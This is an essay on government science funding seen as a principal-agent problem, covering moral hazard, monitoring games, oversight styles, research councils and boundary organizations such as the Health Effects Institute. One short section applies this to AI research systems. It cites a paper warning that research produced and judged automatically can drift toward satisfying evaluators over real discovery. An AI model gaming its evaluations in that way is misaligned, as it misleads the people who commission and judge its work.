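# Government sponsorship of science as a principal-agent problem

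## Why is paying for science a problem of delegation?

Governments pay for much of the world's basic research, but the officials who distribute the money can rarely do the research themselves or judge it closely, so they have to delegate it. Economists and political scientists study such arrangements as principal-agent problems. A principal gives an agent a task and the resources to do it, but the agent knows more about the task and may have somewhat different goals.

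A grant from the 1960s shows why it is difficult for an official to design or check the research the government funds. In 1964 the microbiologist Thomas Brock, then at Indiana University, stopped at Yellowstone National Park and saw algae living in a hot spring. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, gave him a three-year grant to study life in the springs, as Bates recounts in *Biotechnology sector materializes from Yellowstone hot springs*. An official in Washington could hardly have designed the fieldwork. Until then, according to Brock's recollections in *The Yellowstone Microbe That Changed the World*, researchers had studied heat-loving bacteria only in the laboratory, where the cultures grew at up to about 60°C. In late summer 1966 Brock's group took a sample from water at about 69°C, and Hudson Freeze, an undergraduate, grew from it an unknown bacterium,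 *Thermus aquaticus*. The official could not have checked this result without repeating the work.

The NSF had paid for the description of a microbe. Seventeen years after that summer, Kary Mullis of the biotechnology company Cetus got the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) to work. PCR copies DNA in bulk by repeated heating and cooling, so it needed an enzyme that could stand the heat. According to *Decades on, bacterium's discovery feted as paragon of basic science* (Devitt 2013), Mullis's group found one in *T. aquaticus*, which Brock and Freeze had deposited in a public culture collection. Mullis won a Nobel Prize, and Cetus sold the patent for $300 million. "I wouldn't have predicted it," Brock said. Devitt points out that the trips to Yellowstone could as easily have earned a Golden Fleece Award, the prize for government waste that Senator William Proxmire later gave to research grants,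 among other targets. The case is famous because it came out well, so it doesn't show what the average grant returns. But an official in 1966 would have seen much the same paperwork if nothing had ever come of the research.

### Principals, agents and insurance

"The problem of science policy is the problem of delegation," the political scientist David Guston wrote in *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy* (1996). His later book, *Between Politics and Science* (2000), defines a principal as an actor who needs a task done but cannot do it directly, and an agent as the actor who takes the task on. In this sense, shoppers delegate to greengrocers, patients delegate to physicians, and politicians who want to know something about the natural world delegate to scientists.

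Delegation is risky because of information asymmetry, which means that the agent knows more than the principal about the task, the agent's own ability and what the agent is doing. Scientists recognized early that they could use this asymmetry to argue against congressional control. In 1884 Congress set up a commission to examine four federal scientific agencies that together spent about $3 million a year. John Wesley Powell, who ran the Geological Survey, testified that lawmakers could not control research by statute because researchers had to keep changing their plans as they worked. Another scientist complained of a congressman with a brain of "not more than two kitten power". Guston accepts Powell's premise but is less convinced by his conclusion that Congress should fund the work without interfering.

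The government's ignorance would matter less if it wanted the same things as the scientists it funds, but often it does not. A legislature may want cures or weapons, while a scientist wants to follow whatever is interesting. Together, ignorance and differing goals lead to two standard problems, adverse selection and moral hazard, both terms from the insurance trade.

Adverse selection arises before the principal chooses an agent, when it cannot tell good candidates from bad. For example, the people keenest to buy health insurance are often those who expect to fall ill, and they know more about their health than the insurer does. Applicants for research funding likewise know better than the funder whether their idea is sound and whether they can carry it out. Guston also counts as adverse selection the broader disputes over who should do public research, such as whether to fund military or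 civilian laboratories, or whether to fund projects reviewed by other scientists or those earmarked by a legislator.

Moral hazard arises after the principal has chosen an agent, when the principal cannot see what the agent does. Fire insurance gives the owner of a failing business a reason to burn it down, and gives other policyholders a reason to be a little careless. In research, the equivalents are fraud and sloppy work. Guston also mentions a milder form called "bootstrapping", the old laboratory habit of saving money from one grant to spend on a different and usually more exploratory project. The money still pays for research, and the funder may even benefit, but it is not the work the funder chose.

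Insurers spend money on monitoring and incentives to protect themselves. They send physicians to examine applicants and investigators to look at suspicious fires, and they cut premiums for people who install sprinklers. Honest agents also have an interest in these measures, because a careful scientist whose work nobody can check has no easy way to prove that it was done carefully.

### From the voter to the laboratory

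Several delegations separate voters from the scientist. Voters choose a legislature, which creates a funding agency and gives it money and authority. The agency makes a grant, usually to a university, which employs the scientist. Guston describes most of this chain as a repeated structure in which each party in the middle is an agent of the one above it and a principal to the one below. Each party tends to know less about the research than the one below it. Brock's university would have known whether Brock went to Yellowstone, the NSF would have known what the reports claimed, and a member of Congress might have known only the title of the grant.

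Delegation problems can arise between legislators and government agencies, before money reaches a laboratory. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that a government bureau can easily learn what legislators want from their speeches and bills, while legislators cannot learn what the bureau's services ought to cost. As a result, he argued, budgets end up larger than informed legislators would choose. Other scholars, in political science, reply that Congress has many ways to get information, including hearings, confirmations and the budget itself. Guston does not settle the dispute and treats influence as running in both directions.

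The legal form of the award decides how much the agency may expect in return. Under the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency must use a procurement contract when its main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. When it mainly aims to support or stimulate a public purpose, it must use a grant if it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work, and a cooperative agreement if it does. A navy that orders a sonar set signs a contract, and can refuse a set that does not work. The NSF gave Brock a grant, so it had no specified product to refuse. Theorists use the word "contract" more loosely, for any arrangement of duties and rewards between principal and agent, which includes grants. Caswill (2003), in *Principals, agents and contracts*, found that the awards he examined from nine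 public funders in six countries and one supranational funder were all contracts for delegation.

Even when the government buys research by contract, it cannot buy it on the same terms as furniture. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs federal purchasing, generally favors fixed prices. But according to the FAR's *Research and Development Contracting* (2026), buyers of research mostly cannot specify the work in advance or estimate its cost with confidence, so they usually have to reimburse the contractor's costs. Some research contracts require only a level of effort and a report.

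### Why the usual remedies are weak

A buyer who does not understand a product can often wait and see whether it works. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps bought aircraft this way. It announced a competition, and companies built prototypes with their own money. The Air Corps then flew the prototypes at Dayton, Ohio, so the generals could choose one without understanding aerodynamics. The winner got a production contract, and the other companies lost the money they had spent. The economist C. J. Hitch described the practice in a comment printed with Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). By Hitch's time, though, a new aircraft or missile cost between half a billion and two billion dollars to develop. No company could risk that much, so the Air Force chose among drawings instead and paid the costs.

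Basic research has no market price, and Kenneth Arrow explains why one is hard to create. Buyers cannot know what a piece of information is worth to them until they have it, and once they have it they no longer need to pay. Anyone who does buy it can pass it on for almost nothing. These problems are worst for basic research, whose output is mostly used in further research. For these reasons, and because research is risky, Arrow expects private firms to invest too little in it, which is the standard case for public funding. But the government then has no market price by which to judge whether the research it funds is worth the money.

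Waiting for results does not help much when they take decades. The NSF began supporting early studies for LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, in 1975. SpaceNews reports that when the project came before the foundation's board in 1984, the advisers warned of large risks but still recommended a substantial investment. LIGO made its first detection in 2015. A funder cannot sensibly withhold a scientist's salary for forty years, and few of the officials who made the first decisions would still have been in their jobs to take the credit or the blame.

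Then there is the question of what to conclude when a project fails. Arrow traces moral hazard to the difficulty of telling a "state of nature", meaning luck, from a decision by the insured. Research has this difficulty in an acute form. Gross and Bergstrom (2023), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, build an economic model in which nobody who hands out rewards can observe either a scientist's effort or the riskiness of the project. A failure may then mean that the scientist attempted something bold, or it may come from "simple sloth". (Their principal is the scientific community, which controls jobs and prestige. A government has the same trouble and usually less expertise.)

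A funder can learn little from a failed project about whether the scientist worked hard, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose one funded scientist in ten does no work and always fails. On safe projects, where hard-working scientists fail one time in ten, slightly more than half of failures come from scientists who did no work (0.10 out of 0.10 + 0.09). On risky projects, where hard-working scientists fail seven times in ten, only about 14% do (0.10 out of 0.10 + 0.63). A funder that punishes failure on risky projects will therefore mostly punish people who worked hard, while one that forgives every failure will also excuse those who did no work. The funder also may not know whether the project it paid for was safe or risky.

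This partly explains why funders pay for costs and not for results, although Arrow admits that this arrangement seems to invite waste. Payment by results would leave the inventor with risks that no insurer would cover. Arrow compares research to professional advice, where the client pays for the seller's best judgment and not for a particular outcome. Researchers still have some incentive to perform well, because past performance affects who gets the next award. But this check is slow and imprecise, and it works only as well as someone can judge that performance.

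### The post-war bargain in the United States

For about three decades after 1945, the American answer was roughly to trust the scientists. Writers on science policy came to call this the "social contract for science", under which the government pays, scientists run their own affairs, and society receives the benefits. No one signed such a contract, and Guston notes in *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2000) that the phrase does not even appear in *Science, The Endless Frontier*, the report by presidential adviser Vannevar Bush that most people cite as its source.

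Guston finds that it rested on two assumptions. One was that scientists police themselves, so the government need not worry about integrity. The other was the "linear model", in which basic research leads to applied research, then to products, and then to public benefit, so the government need not worry about productivity either. Braun (2003), in *Lasting tensions in research policy-making*, uses a harsher term for past practice, "blind delegation".

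The arrangement made some sense. In *Understanding the Social Contract for Science*, a chapter of the 2000 book, Guston draws on later work by Arrow to argue that closing the gap in knowledge between principal and agent can cost so much that a simple contract, without monitoring or special incentives, becomes attractive. Relying on trust avoided much of that cost. The arrangement also survived considerable political trouble, including disputes over scientists' loyalty in the 1950s and over the usefulness of basic research in the late 1960s.

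Congress began to doubt both assumptions in the late 1970s. Committees in the House and Senate examined cases of scientific misconduct. Philip Handler, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, told Congress that the scientific community dealt with such cases in "an effective, democratic, and self-correcting mode". Congress was not reassured, and required institutions that applied for funds to have procedures for handling allegations. Further pressure led to a federal oversight office, now the Office of Research Integrity. In the same period, legislators began to suspect that the American economy was weak partly because discoveries never left the laboratory. The Bayh-Dole and Stevenson-Wydler Acts of 1980, with a further law in 1986, moved patent rights from the government towards the institutions and researchers who made the inventions, and gave them a share of the proceeds.

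Guston interprets the two changes as a single shift. The government had assumed that scientists would be honest and productive, but it now monitored their integrity and offered incentives for productivity, much as an insurer would. New "boundary organizations", which answered to both politicians and scientists, handled much of the monitoring and incentives.

The account is persuasive about what Congress added, but seems less persuasive that monitoring and incentives replaced trust. The statute that tells agencies to expect no substantial involvement in the work they fund by grant dates from 1978, just before the supposed change, and is still law. Congress added monitoring and incentives to a system that still relied on trust. The new incentives also reward only what someone can patent, and Guston says that productivity means more than intellectual property. Brock's grant, for example, would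 probably have scored zero on a count of royalties, because he had put the bacterium where anyone could have it for little or nothing, and the patent money from PCR went to Cetus and then to the drug company Roche.

### The same question for AI

People who commission work from AI research systems can now face the same problem as the official who funds science. An AI research system is an AI model, or a team of models, that plans, runs and writes up research with little human help. Whoever commissions the work is a principal, and may be unable to judge the result. A funder of human scientists can at least ask another scientist to read the paper, but that works only while there are enough competent readers for the number of papers, and AI research systems may produce far more than people can read. Principals will then be tempted to rely on scores and automated reviews. *Winning Reviews, Losing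 Discovery?* (2026) warns that research can then become good at satisfying evaluation while adding less to discovery, and that automation makes research adapt faster to whatever evaluators reward. The paper cites earlier work on human science in which selection by publication record spread weaker methods without any deliberate misconduct.

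## When should a funder trust scientists and when should it monitor them?

Once a scientist has the grant, the funder can check on the work or leave the scientist alone. Checking costs money and takes up the scientist's time, while leaving the scientist alone invites moral hazard. *Science policies as principal-agent games* (Van der Meulen, 1998) models this choice as a game in which the government either trusts or monitors and the scientist either complies or does not. *Principal–agent theory and research policy* (Braun and Guston, 2003) reports that the game has no stable Nash equilibrium, which means that for any pair of choices, at least one side would want to change its own.

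### A single grant

If the funder trusts scientists, they can gain by doing less than the grant requires, which economists call shirking. If scientists shirk, the funder does better to monitor them, and if the funder monitors, scientists do better to comply. But once they all comply, monitoring wastes money, so the funder goes back to trusting them, and they can again gain by shirking.

An example with invented numbers, not van der Meulen's, shows how often a scientist would shirk and a funder would monitor. A scientist gains g = 2 by shirking undetected, perhaps in time for other work, and loses f = 8 if caught. Monitoring a grant costs the funder m = 1. The funder loses 10 when shirking goes undetected, and monitoring recovers all of it, so R = 10.

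| | Scientist complies | Scientist shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Funder trusts | Funder 0, scientist 0 | Funder −10, scientist +2 |
| Funder monitors | Funder −1, scientist 0 | Funder −1, scientist −8 |

No cell of the table is stable, but there is a stable combination of monitoring and shirking rates, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. If the funder monitors with probability p, shirking earns the scientist (1 − p)g − pf on average. Complying earns zero, so the two choices are equally good for the scientist when p = g/(g + f), or 20%. If the scientist shirks with probability s, monitoring recovers sR on average and costs m, so the funder breaks even on monitoring when s = m/R, or 10%. At those rates, neither side can do better by changing its behavior.

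Heavier penalties don't help the funder in this example. If the penalty f rises from 8 to 18, the funder needs to monitor only 10% of grants instead of 20%, but scientists still shirk 10% of the time. The funder's average loss stays at 1 per grant because what it saves on monitoring it loses by catching fewer shirkers. Cheaper monitoring does help. If the monitoring cost m falls to 0.5, the shirking rate falls to 5% and the funder's average loss falls to 0.5 per grant.

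The result on penalties depends on the funder deciding separately for each grant whether monitoring is worth it. If the funder could commit to monitoring 21% of grants whatever happened, scientists would comply because shirking would leave them worse off on average, and the funder would lose only 0.21 per grant. Heavier penalties would then save money, since with f = 18 the funder would need to monitor only just over 10% of grants. This commitment is hard to keep, because inspectors who never find shirking are easy to cut when budgets are tight.

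The example also assumes that monitoring always catches a shirker. If it works only half the time, the funder has to monitor 40% of grants and the shirking rate doubles to 20%. If it works less than one time in five, even monitoring every grant would not deter anyone. Failure to detect shirking is probably the more serious problem in research, where officials may not understand the work they are checking.

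A Dutch case shows how monitoring can fail. In 1993 the Dutch government named eight research areas that universities had to strengthen. The universities drew up plans or showed that they had already strengthened these areas. According to van der Meulen's *The Use of S&T Indicators in Science Policy* (1997), the government eventually lost track of the process and could tell only in general terms whether the universities had followed its priorities. Governments have also tried to make monitoring easier with indicators such as citation counts. Van der Meulen notes that officials can often interpret these indicators without help, but that relying on them limits control to what they cover.

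### Repeated dealings

Most funders and scientists expect to deal with each other again. Braun and Guston report van der Meulen's second result, that cooperation can become stable in a long relationship because each side then has something to lose.

To continue the invented example, suppose that each grant is worth 3 to a scientist who complies and has an 80% chance of leading to another. Future grants are then worth 12 on average (3 × 0.8/0.2). Shirking still gains the scientist 2 today. If the chance that shirking is discovered and ends the funding is more than one in six, the scientist does better to comply, even if the funder never monitors. But if the chance of another grant is only 50%, future grants are worth just 3, and the chance of discovery has to exceed two in three. The prospect of future grants therefore does much less to deter shirking when renewal is close to a lottery, and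 it does little to deter a scientist who is about to retire.

Van der Meulen argued in 1997 that the principal has to trust the agent to some extent, because complete monitoring is impossible, and that in long relationships the agent must also be able to trust the principal. Scientists are likely to keep performing well if they can count on a reward for it, such as continued funding or some autonomy. Braun and Guston add that principals can shirk too, by failing to provide the resources they agreed to, and that the literature often ignores this.

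Van der Meulen identifies four structures that help to stabilize cooperation:

- Funding agencies can balance the interests of politicians and scientists.
- Both sides have an interest in peer review, in which researchers judge the work of others in their field. Scientists use each other's results, so they have their own reasons to evaluate them, and the government gets monitoring that it could not do itself.
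- Politicians and scientists may come to agree on the goals of policy. A scientist who wants what the funder wants has less to gain from shirking.
- The funder can organize competition among scientists, so that it can replace one who performs badly.

Competition seems the least dependable of these. It makes the threat of replacement credible, but the example suggests that when competition is very strong, the next grant is so unlikely that a scientist has little to lose.

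### Inspections and complaints

A funder that decides to monitor must also choose how. The usual distinction comes from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which is about how Congress oversees government agencies. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarize its two types of oversight. "Police patrol" oversight is centralized, active and costly. Congress reads documents, commissions studies, sends people into the field and holds hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agencies for it. A legislature that does few inspections may therefore still be in control if it responds to complaints.

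Lupia and McCubbins note in *Learning from Oversight* (1994) that scholars disagree about whether such oversight is enough to keep expert bureaucrats from misleading legislators.

For a research funder, a patrol might be a site visit or a check on a random sample of grants. An alarm might come from a junior colleague, or from a rival laboratory that tries and fails to build on a result. Alarms are attractive because other people do most of the watching and because complaints direct the funder to suspicious cases. Suppose ten out of a hundred funded scientists shirk, and the funder receives complaints about five of them and, wrongly, about five of the ninety who comply. Investigating the ten complaints would catch five shirkers, while ten random inspections would catch one on average.

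But nobody complains about the other five shirkers, and they are unlikely to be a random sample. A complaint requires someone who notices the problem, cares about it and is willing to speak up. Someone will probably object to a false result in a crowded field within a year or two, but a false result that nobody uses may never be challenged. The unused result may also do less harm, though the funder has still paid for it. A funder that relies mainly on complaints therefore has reason to reserve a few random inspections for work that few other people read.

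### From blind delegation to networks

Governments have changed how they delegate to scientists over the decades. *Rada badawcza jako agent i pryncypał* (Przegrocki and Jabłecka, 2013), a Polish article on research councils, lists five modes of delegation that Braun identified: blind delegation, incentives, steady state, contracts and networks. *Intermediating Policy and Science* (Slipersaeter, Lepori and Dinges, 2007) gives rough dates for them.

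Blind delegation, which amounts to always trusting scientists, was typical up to the 1960s. By the end of the 1970s, governments were curbing public spending, and they moved to incentives and the "steady state". Braun concludes that the steady state produced more research oriented to society's needs but did not reduce the tension between what policy-makers wanted and the independence of scientists.

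The last two modes emerged in the 1990s. In delegation by contract, the government still believes strongly in political guidance and sets out what it expects. A chapter by Kaare Aagaard and Karen Siune in the Danish Institute for Studies in Research and Research Policy's *Science Policy* (2001) describes contracts between governments and research institutions that range from fairly vague goals to specific numbers of publications or patents. In delegation to networks, the state acts as a "facilitator", helping scientists organize their own cooperation with the people who will use the research.

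Braun argues that both newer modes can make moral hazard less likely, because they change how scientists weigh the drawbacks of doing research that politicians or users want. But in their introduction to the same journal issue, Braun and Guston say that the market-oriented option, apparently the contract mode, increases moral hazard. They call networks promising. But Klerkx and Leeuwis (2008), in *Delegation of authority in research funding to networks*, studied Dutch agricultural research and found that delegating authority to networks created several new tensions and required government, researchers, intermediaries and users to adjust their roles substantially.

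The theory does not settle whether a funder of basic research should reward scientists' behavior or their results. Przegrocki and Jabłecka set out conditions for choosing between the two, taken from the management scholar Kathleen Eisenhardt. Rewarding behavior works better when results are uncertain and hard to measure and when the relationship is long, all of which fits basic research. But it also works better when the principal can list in advance what the agent ought to do, and in basic research the principal usually cannot. Przegrocki and Jabłecka mostly favor paying for activity, as a grant does.

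### What scientists do with the freedom

According to Braun and Guston, Caswill's study of awards by ten public funders found that funders rarely monitored their contracts, and that scientists had considerable freedom in carrying them out but seldom abused it. This differs from the single-grant game, in which scientists shirk if funders rarely monitor. Braun and Guston's explanation is close to the repeated game. Scientists comply because they want the next grant, and the scientific staff in funding agencies have their own interest in leaving researchers free. Przegrocki and Jabłecka add that, on Caswill's account, funders deliberately allow this freedom in their contracts because they trust scientists.

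This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Braun and Guston call the study exploratory, and ten funders is a small sample. Caswill also worked for one of Britain's research councils around that time, which would have given a better view of funders than perhaps of laboratories. The larger problem is that a funder is unlikely to find abuse if it rarely looks for it.

In the Danish institute's volume, Norma Morris of University College London presents a study of the relationship from the scientists' side. It draws on interviews with 74 people, most of them scientists and support staff in four British university departments of biology or biomedicine, and six of them from funding bodies. Morris was surprised to find that researchers were quite willing to accept direction on what to study, though they set limits to it. They "sculpted" proposals to fit the funder's priorities, promised some deliverables,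 and kept their own long-term projects going in the background.

Some also spent money from one grant on preliminary work for another. "The NERC grant will fund my next application," one said, referring to the Natural Environment Research Council. Another complained that assessment took so long that the project was almost finished by the time the council had processed the application. Morris points out that, formally, some of these scientists were misappropriating funds. Yet council representatives said they would be sympathetic if the scientists did good work.

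The game helps explain the councils' attitude. When a biologist spends leftover money on a promising pilot study, the funder loses little and may even gain. If monitoring costs 1 and would recover only 0.5, the funder is always better off not monitoring, and the cell of the table in which the funder trusts and the scientist quietly departs from the terms of the grant becomes stable. Caswill and Morris may therefore have seen much the same behavior, which is abuse if judged by the grant conditions but might not be if judged only by whether the funder got good research.

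Morris suggests that turning a blind eye may be a practical way to cope with the unpredictability of science, or it may be collusion that lets councils go on funding science in something like the old way while appearing to steer it. Morris thinks both sides benefit, but had worked for a research council, and warns against generalizing from four departments in the biological sciences. *Academic researchers as 'agents' of science policy* (Morris, 2003), a later paper, examines the features of the British system that soften these tensions and leave academics considerable freedom.

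Even if everyone involved is content with the arrangement, it makes it hard for a council to find out whether its priorities changed any research or only the wording of the proposals. Morris found that the councils did not normally say what outcomes they wanted, and that their evaluations did not link back to the policies behind the grants.

Shove (2003), in *Principals, agents, actors and research programmes*, examined programs run by the United Kingdom, the European Union and the European Science Foundation, and found that researchers moved between them and used them for their own ends. Shove concedes that this is what principal-agent theorists call shirking, but argues that the theory misses something more basic, the cumulative effect of this behavior. Scientists join many programs at once and build networks across them, and the programs then develop in ways that neither the agency nor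 the program director can prevent.

Braun and Guston reply that the theory covers this case. A principal with several agents benefits only if the agents compete, and these agents were cooperating, so unsurprisingly they used the programs for their own purposes. Their reply explains well why the directors lost control, but it seems a weaker answer to Shove, whose point was about the combined effect of many such relationships. A funder could monitor every grant in ten programs, find each one in order, and never learn that all ten programs were funding the same group's agenda.

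## Why do governments put agencies between themselves and scientists?

Many governments give much of their science funding to an agency, such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or a research council, and let it choose the projects, rather than paying scientists through an ordinary ministry. Braun and Guston explain this partly by the knowledge of the agency's staff, who work close to the research and can combine what many scientists tell them. The agency also saves politicians work, because they negotiate one budget with one body and leave it to deal with thousands of applicants. Finally, politicians can influence an agency more easily than they can influence scientists, because it depends on them directly and its founding rules commit it to serving their interests.

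In the single-grant game, cheaper monitoring reduced shirking, and an agency that knows the field should be able to monitor more cheaply than a ministry. But the agency is also an agent and may have goals of its own.

### Three parties

In Guston's chain of delegation, the agency works for the legislature and the scientist works for the agency. In *Who Governs Intermediary Agencies?*, Braun (1993) examined agencies in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and argued that the usual two-party model leaves out the "third party", the scientists who receive the money. Agencies form cooperative, almost symbiotic relationships with these scientists.

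Governments use agencies because directing scientists requires scientists' help. If a ministry tells a medical research agency to spend more on dementia, the agency has to ask neuroscientists which questions they could answer in five years. It then needs good neuroscientists to apply and others to judge the applications. The best of them will stay away if they think the program is foolish, so the agency bargains with them, perhaps by widening the call to include basic work on how neurons age. The ministry gets a dementia program that scientists take seriously, and some of the money pays for work they wanted to do anyway.

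Braun calls the agency a "double-edged sword" for policy-makers. Scientists are more willing to accept political programs from an agency close to them, but the programs then become subject to compromise and coalition building inside the agency.

Braun and Guston explain why the relationships between politicians and a research council, and between the council and scientists, can't be treated as two separate principal-agent relationships. Scientists have too much influence over a research council's decisions to count simply as its agents. Each relationship also affects the other. If a council favors scientists, politicians will try to tighten their control over it, and if politicians force the council to comply, scientists will cooperate with it differently. A council does best when it can balance the two sides, which requires a good deal of independence from both.

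### Capture by scientists and by politicians

An agency that loses this balance may serve one side at the expense of the other, which political scientists call capture. Braun and the science policy scholar Arie Rip both stress that the direction of capture has changed. In the "science-push" period after the Second World War, scientists' interests dominated and seemed to have captured the research councils. By 2003, Braun and Guston thought that political interests were increasingly capturing them. They expected either kind of capture to eventually destabilize the arrangement and push agencies to seek a new balance.

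This is a rather broad account of the history. Guston points out that the extent of capture varies greatly between countries, and that the semi-public European councils have different resources from the NIH, which is fully part of the government. Capture is also hard to recognize from outside. When an agency full of biologists decides to fund more basic biology, it may be favoring its friends or giving the expert judgment the government created it to provide.

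A better test would be whether the agency changes what scientists study, but there is little evidence on this. Gläser and Laudel's review, *Governing Science* (2016), found that scholars had mostly studied how councils select proposals, and had hardly explored how councils bring about particular changes in the content of research. The few interview studies suggest that councils' priorities have some effect, even though applicants often just describe their existing plans in terms that match those priorities.

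### Boundary organizations

Guston's answer to the problem of balance is the boundary organization, a body that answers to both politics and science and produces things both can use. Its success depends on satisfying principals on each side, because it needs resources from both. According to Kennedy (2018), in *Supporting Scientific Advice through a Boundary Organization*, Guston sets three criteria:

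- It provides a space in which people can legitimately create and use "boundary objects" and "standardized packages".
- Principals and agents both take part, along with professional mediators.
- It sits between two distinct social worlds and has definite lines of accountability to each.

A boundary object is something that different groups can work on together while each understands it in its own way. Guston's example is a tomato, which the grower and the cook both recognize but value for different reasons. A standardized package combines such objects with shared methods, so it is less ambiguous than a boundary object alone and more likely to change how people work.

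Guston's boundary organization overlaps with Braun's intermediary agency, but Guston expects it to do more. Braun's agency improves communication but leaves scientists considerable power over the choice of research. In a boundary organization, staff and outside scientists produce something together that each side can use for its own purposes. Arguments about where science ends and politics begins then become part of the organization's daily work and are less likely to break out between a congressional committee and a laboratory.

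### Patents as a shared measure

Guston's main examples are the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases, and the NIH's Office of Technology Transfer. The laws of the 1980s gave research institutions and inventors a stake in patents, but few biologists know how to write a patent claim or find a company to license it. The technology transfer office employed lawyers and marketing and licensing specialists alongside scientists to do this work. *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science* (Guston, 1999) describes the office as a successful agent for both politicians and scientists.

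A patent suits this purpose because both researchers and policy-makers want it. In Guston's example of a recombinant bacterium, the researcher values the patent because it shows who made the discovery first, after years of work. The policy-maker values it because it might lead to a drug that can be sold, and treats a field more generously as it produces more patents. Royalties also serve both sides. Evaluators count them as evidence that public research contributes to the economy, and researchers use them to supplement their laboratory budgets and their own income, as Guston describes in Issues in Science and Technology. Politicians who cannot judge the biology can still compare licenses from year to year.

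Universities set up similar offices. *Dockets Deals and Sagas* cites a survey from 2000 in which 132 of 142 American universities had begun formal technology transfer, 53 of them in the 1990s. US universities received about 350 patents in 1980 and about 3,300 in 2004.

The growth in university patents shows that universities accepted patent counts as a measure, but it is weaker evidence that research became more productive, because a university can raise its count by patenting discoveries it would once have only published. The 1980 Bayh-Dole Act is the obvious explanation for the growth, but scholars have not fully settled why it began. If both sides are satisfied with a measure, they may also be less likely to ask what it leaves out.

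### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute in Boston deals with a harder case, in which its two sponsors want different answers. In 1977 the US Clean Air Act required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. Relations between the industry and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were poor, and each side produced defensive science to use against the other. Greenbaum (2022), who was the institute's president, recounts in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* how the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to look for something better and launched the institute in 1980.

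The EPA and the vehicle industry share the core funding and must both approve the institute's board. They can also suggest priorities for the five-year research plan, but their influence is supposed to end there. The board appoints a research committee without the sponsors' approval, and this committee chooses projects by competition. A separate committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes all of them, whichever side they favor, with the reviewers' commentary. The institute takes no position on policy. Each sponsor therefore gives up the power to choose or suppress a study, and in return gets results that the other sponsor will find harder to dismiss.

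The best-known test of the arrangement was the dispute over the Harvard Six Cities study, which linked fine particles in the air to early death. The EPA was using such evidence to set pollution limits. In 1997, protesters from an industry-backed group came to Washington in white lab coats to demand that Harvard release the data. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* recounts that the researchers said they could not, because they had promised participants confidentiality. Congress, the EPA and industry all called for an independent reanalysis, and the institute organized one with full access to the data.

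Krewski, Burnett and colleagues, in *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, first audited a sample of the original records and reproduced the numerical results. The audit found two wrong dates of death among 250 records, and 14 discrepancies in 249 questionnaires on exposure to dust at work. The team then tried other statistical models to see whether the findings depended on the original modeling choices. Inside Climate News reports that the reanalysis affirmed the findings and that government officials later tried to neutralize them. So the institute could settle whether the data supported the result, but it could not make everyone accept the regulation that followed.

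This kind of trust is slow to build. In 1986 the institute had completed only four projects and had 49 under way, according to *Air Quality Standards*, a review by the US General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress. Trust also depends on the sponsors' continued support. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* shows that EPA grants to the main air pollution program fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA's total payments rose because it spent more on a separate energy research program. A single year's accounts may reflect little more than the timing of grants. But if the government's share of the main program stayed low, opponents of an inconvenient result could more easily call it industry science.

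### Doubts about the concept

Guston's criteria are fairly strict, but later writers have loosened them. Kennedy reports that some apply the term to almost any body that mediates between science and policy, or that helps opposing groups to collaborate. Kennedy's own case is the California Ocean Science Trust, which advises the state on matters such as whether to leave parts of old oil platforms in the sea as reefs. To fit it to Guston's criteria, Kennedy makes the public and the environment the principals and government officials the agents, whereas in Guston's account of the NIH, politicians are principals. If analysts can assign the roles so freely, almost any advisory body will qualify, and perhaps so will the AI institutes that some governments have set up.

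It is also doubtful whether anyone can separate science from politics, the two worlds that such a body is supposed to join. A member of the trust's staff spoke of "only reviewing the science, not the management or policy". Kennedy thinks this was reasonable in context, since policy bodies had already defined the questions, but notes that other scholars believe science and politics always overlap. Guston's view is closer to those scholars' than the staff member's was, but Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, still warns that if the boundary blurs, science may start to copy the habits of politics without reflection, or politics those of science.

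The concept also explains success better than it predicts it. Guston criticizes earlier work for failing to say why some organizations held the two sides together and others collapsed, but then proposes to treat a boundary organization's success as evidence that the boundary is stable. This comes close to saying that the organizations that work are the ones that satisfy both sides. The concept doesn't explain how a government could build one, or what happens when one of the principals no longer wants the arrangement.

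### When the principal breaks its word

The principal can shirk too, and a scientist is especially vulnerable to this partway through a project. By then the laboratory has hired staff and recruited patients, and there may be no other buyer for a half-finished study.

Jane Clougherty, an environmental health scientist at Drexel University, was using records of emergency room visits across New York State to study how heat and air pollution together affect children. The EPA cancelled her grant in May 2025, with a year of research left. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* describes it as one of many projects the administration cut partway through that spring. When The 19th (2025) asked about the cancellations, an EPA spokesperson blamed the previous administration for forcing a "radical agenda" of diversity programs and environmental justice on the agency, but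 did not say that Clougherty had done the work badly. The cancellations affected thousands of researchers across the NIH, the EPA and other agencies.

Such cancellations can also weaken the incentive to behave well. Suppose that, in the earlier example of repeated grants, the funder drops one compliant scientist in four before each renewal, for reasons unrelated to the work. The chance of another grant falls from 80% to 60%, and the value of future grants falls from 12 to 4.5. To deter the same shirking, the chance of catching it would have to exceed 44%, up from about 17%.

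Since 2020, federal grant rules have allowed agencies to include terms that let them end an award that no longer serves program goals or agency priorities. Recipients argued that ending their awards was still illegal because the agencies had acted arbitrarily or had overridden what Congress had funded. Scientists sued, and so did some community groups. Atwater (2025) reported on a case that two North Carolina nonprofits had joined with organizations from other states.

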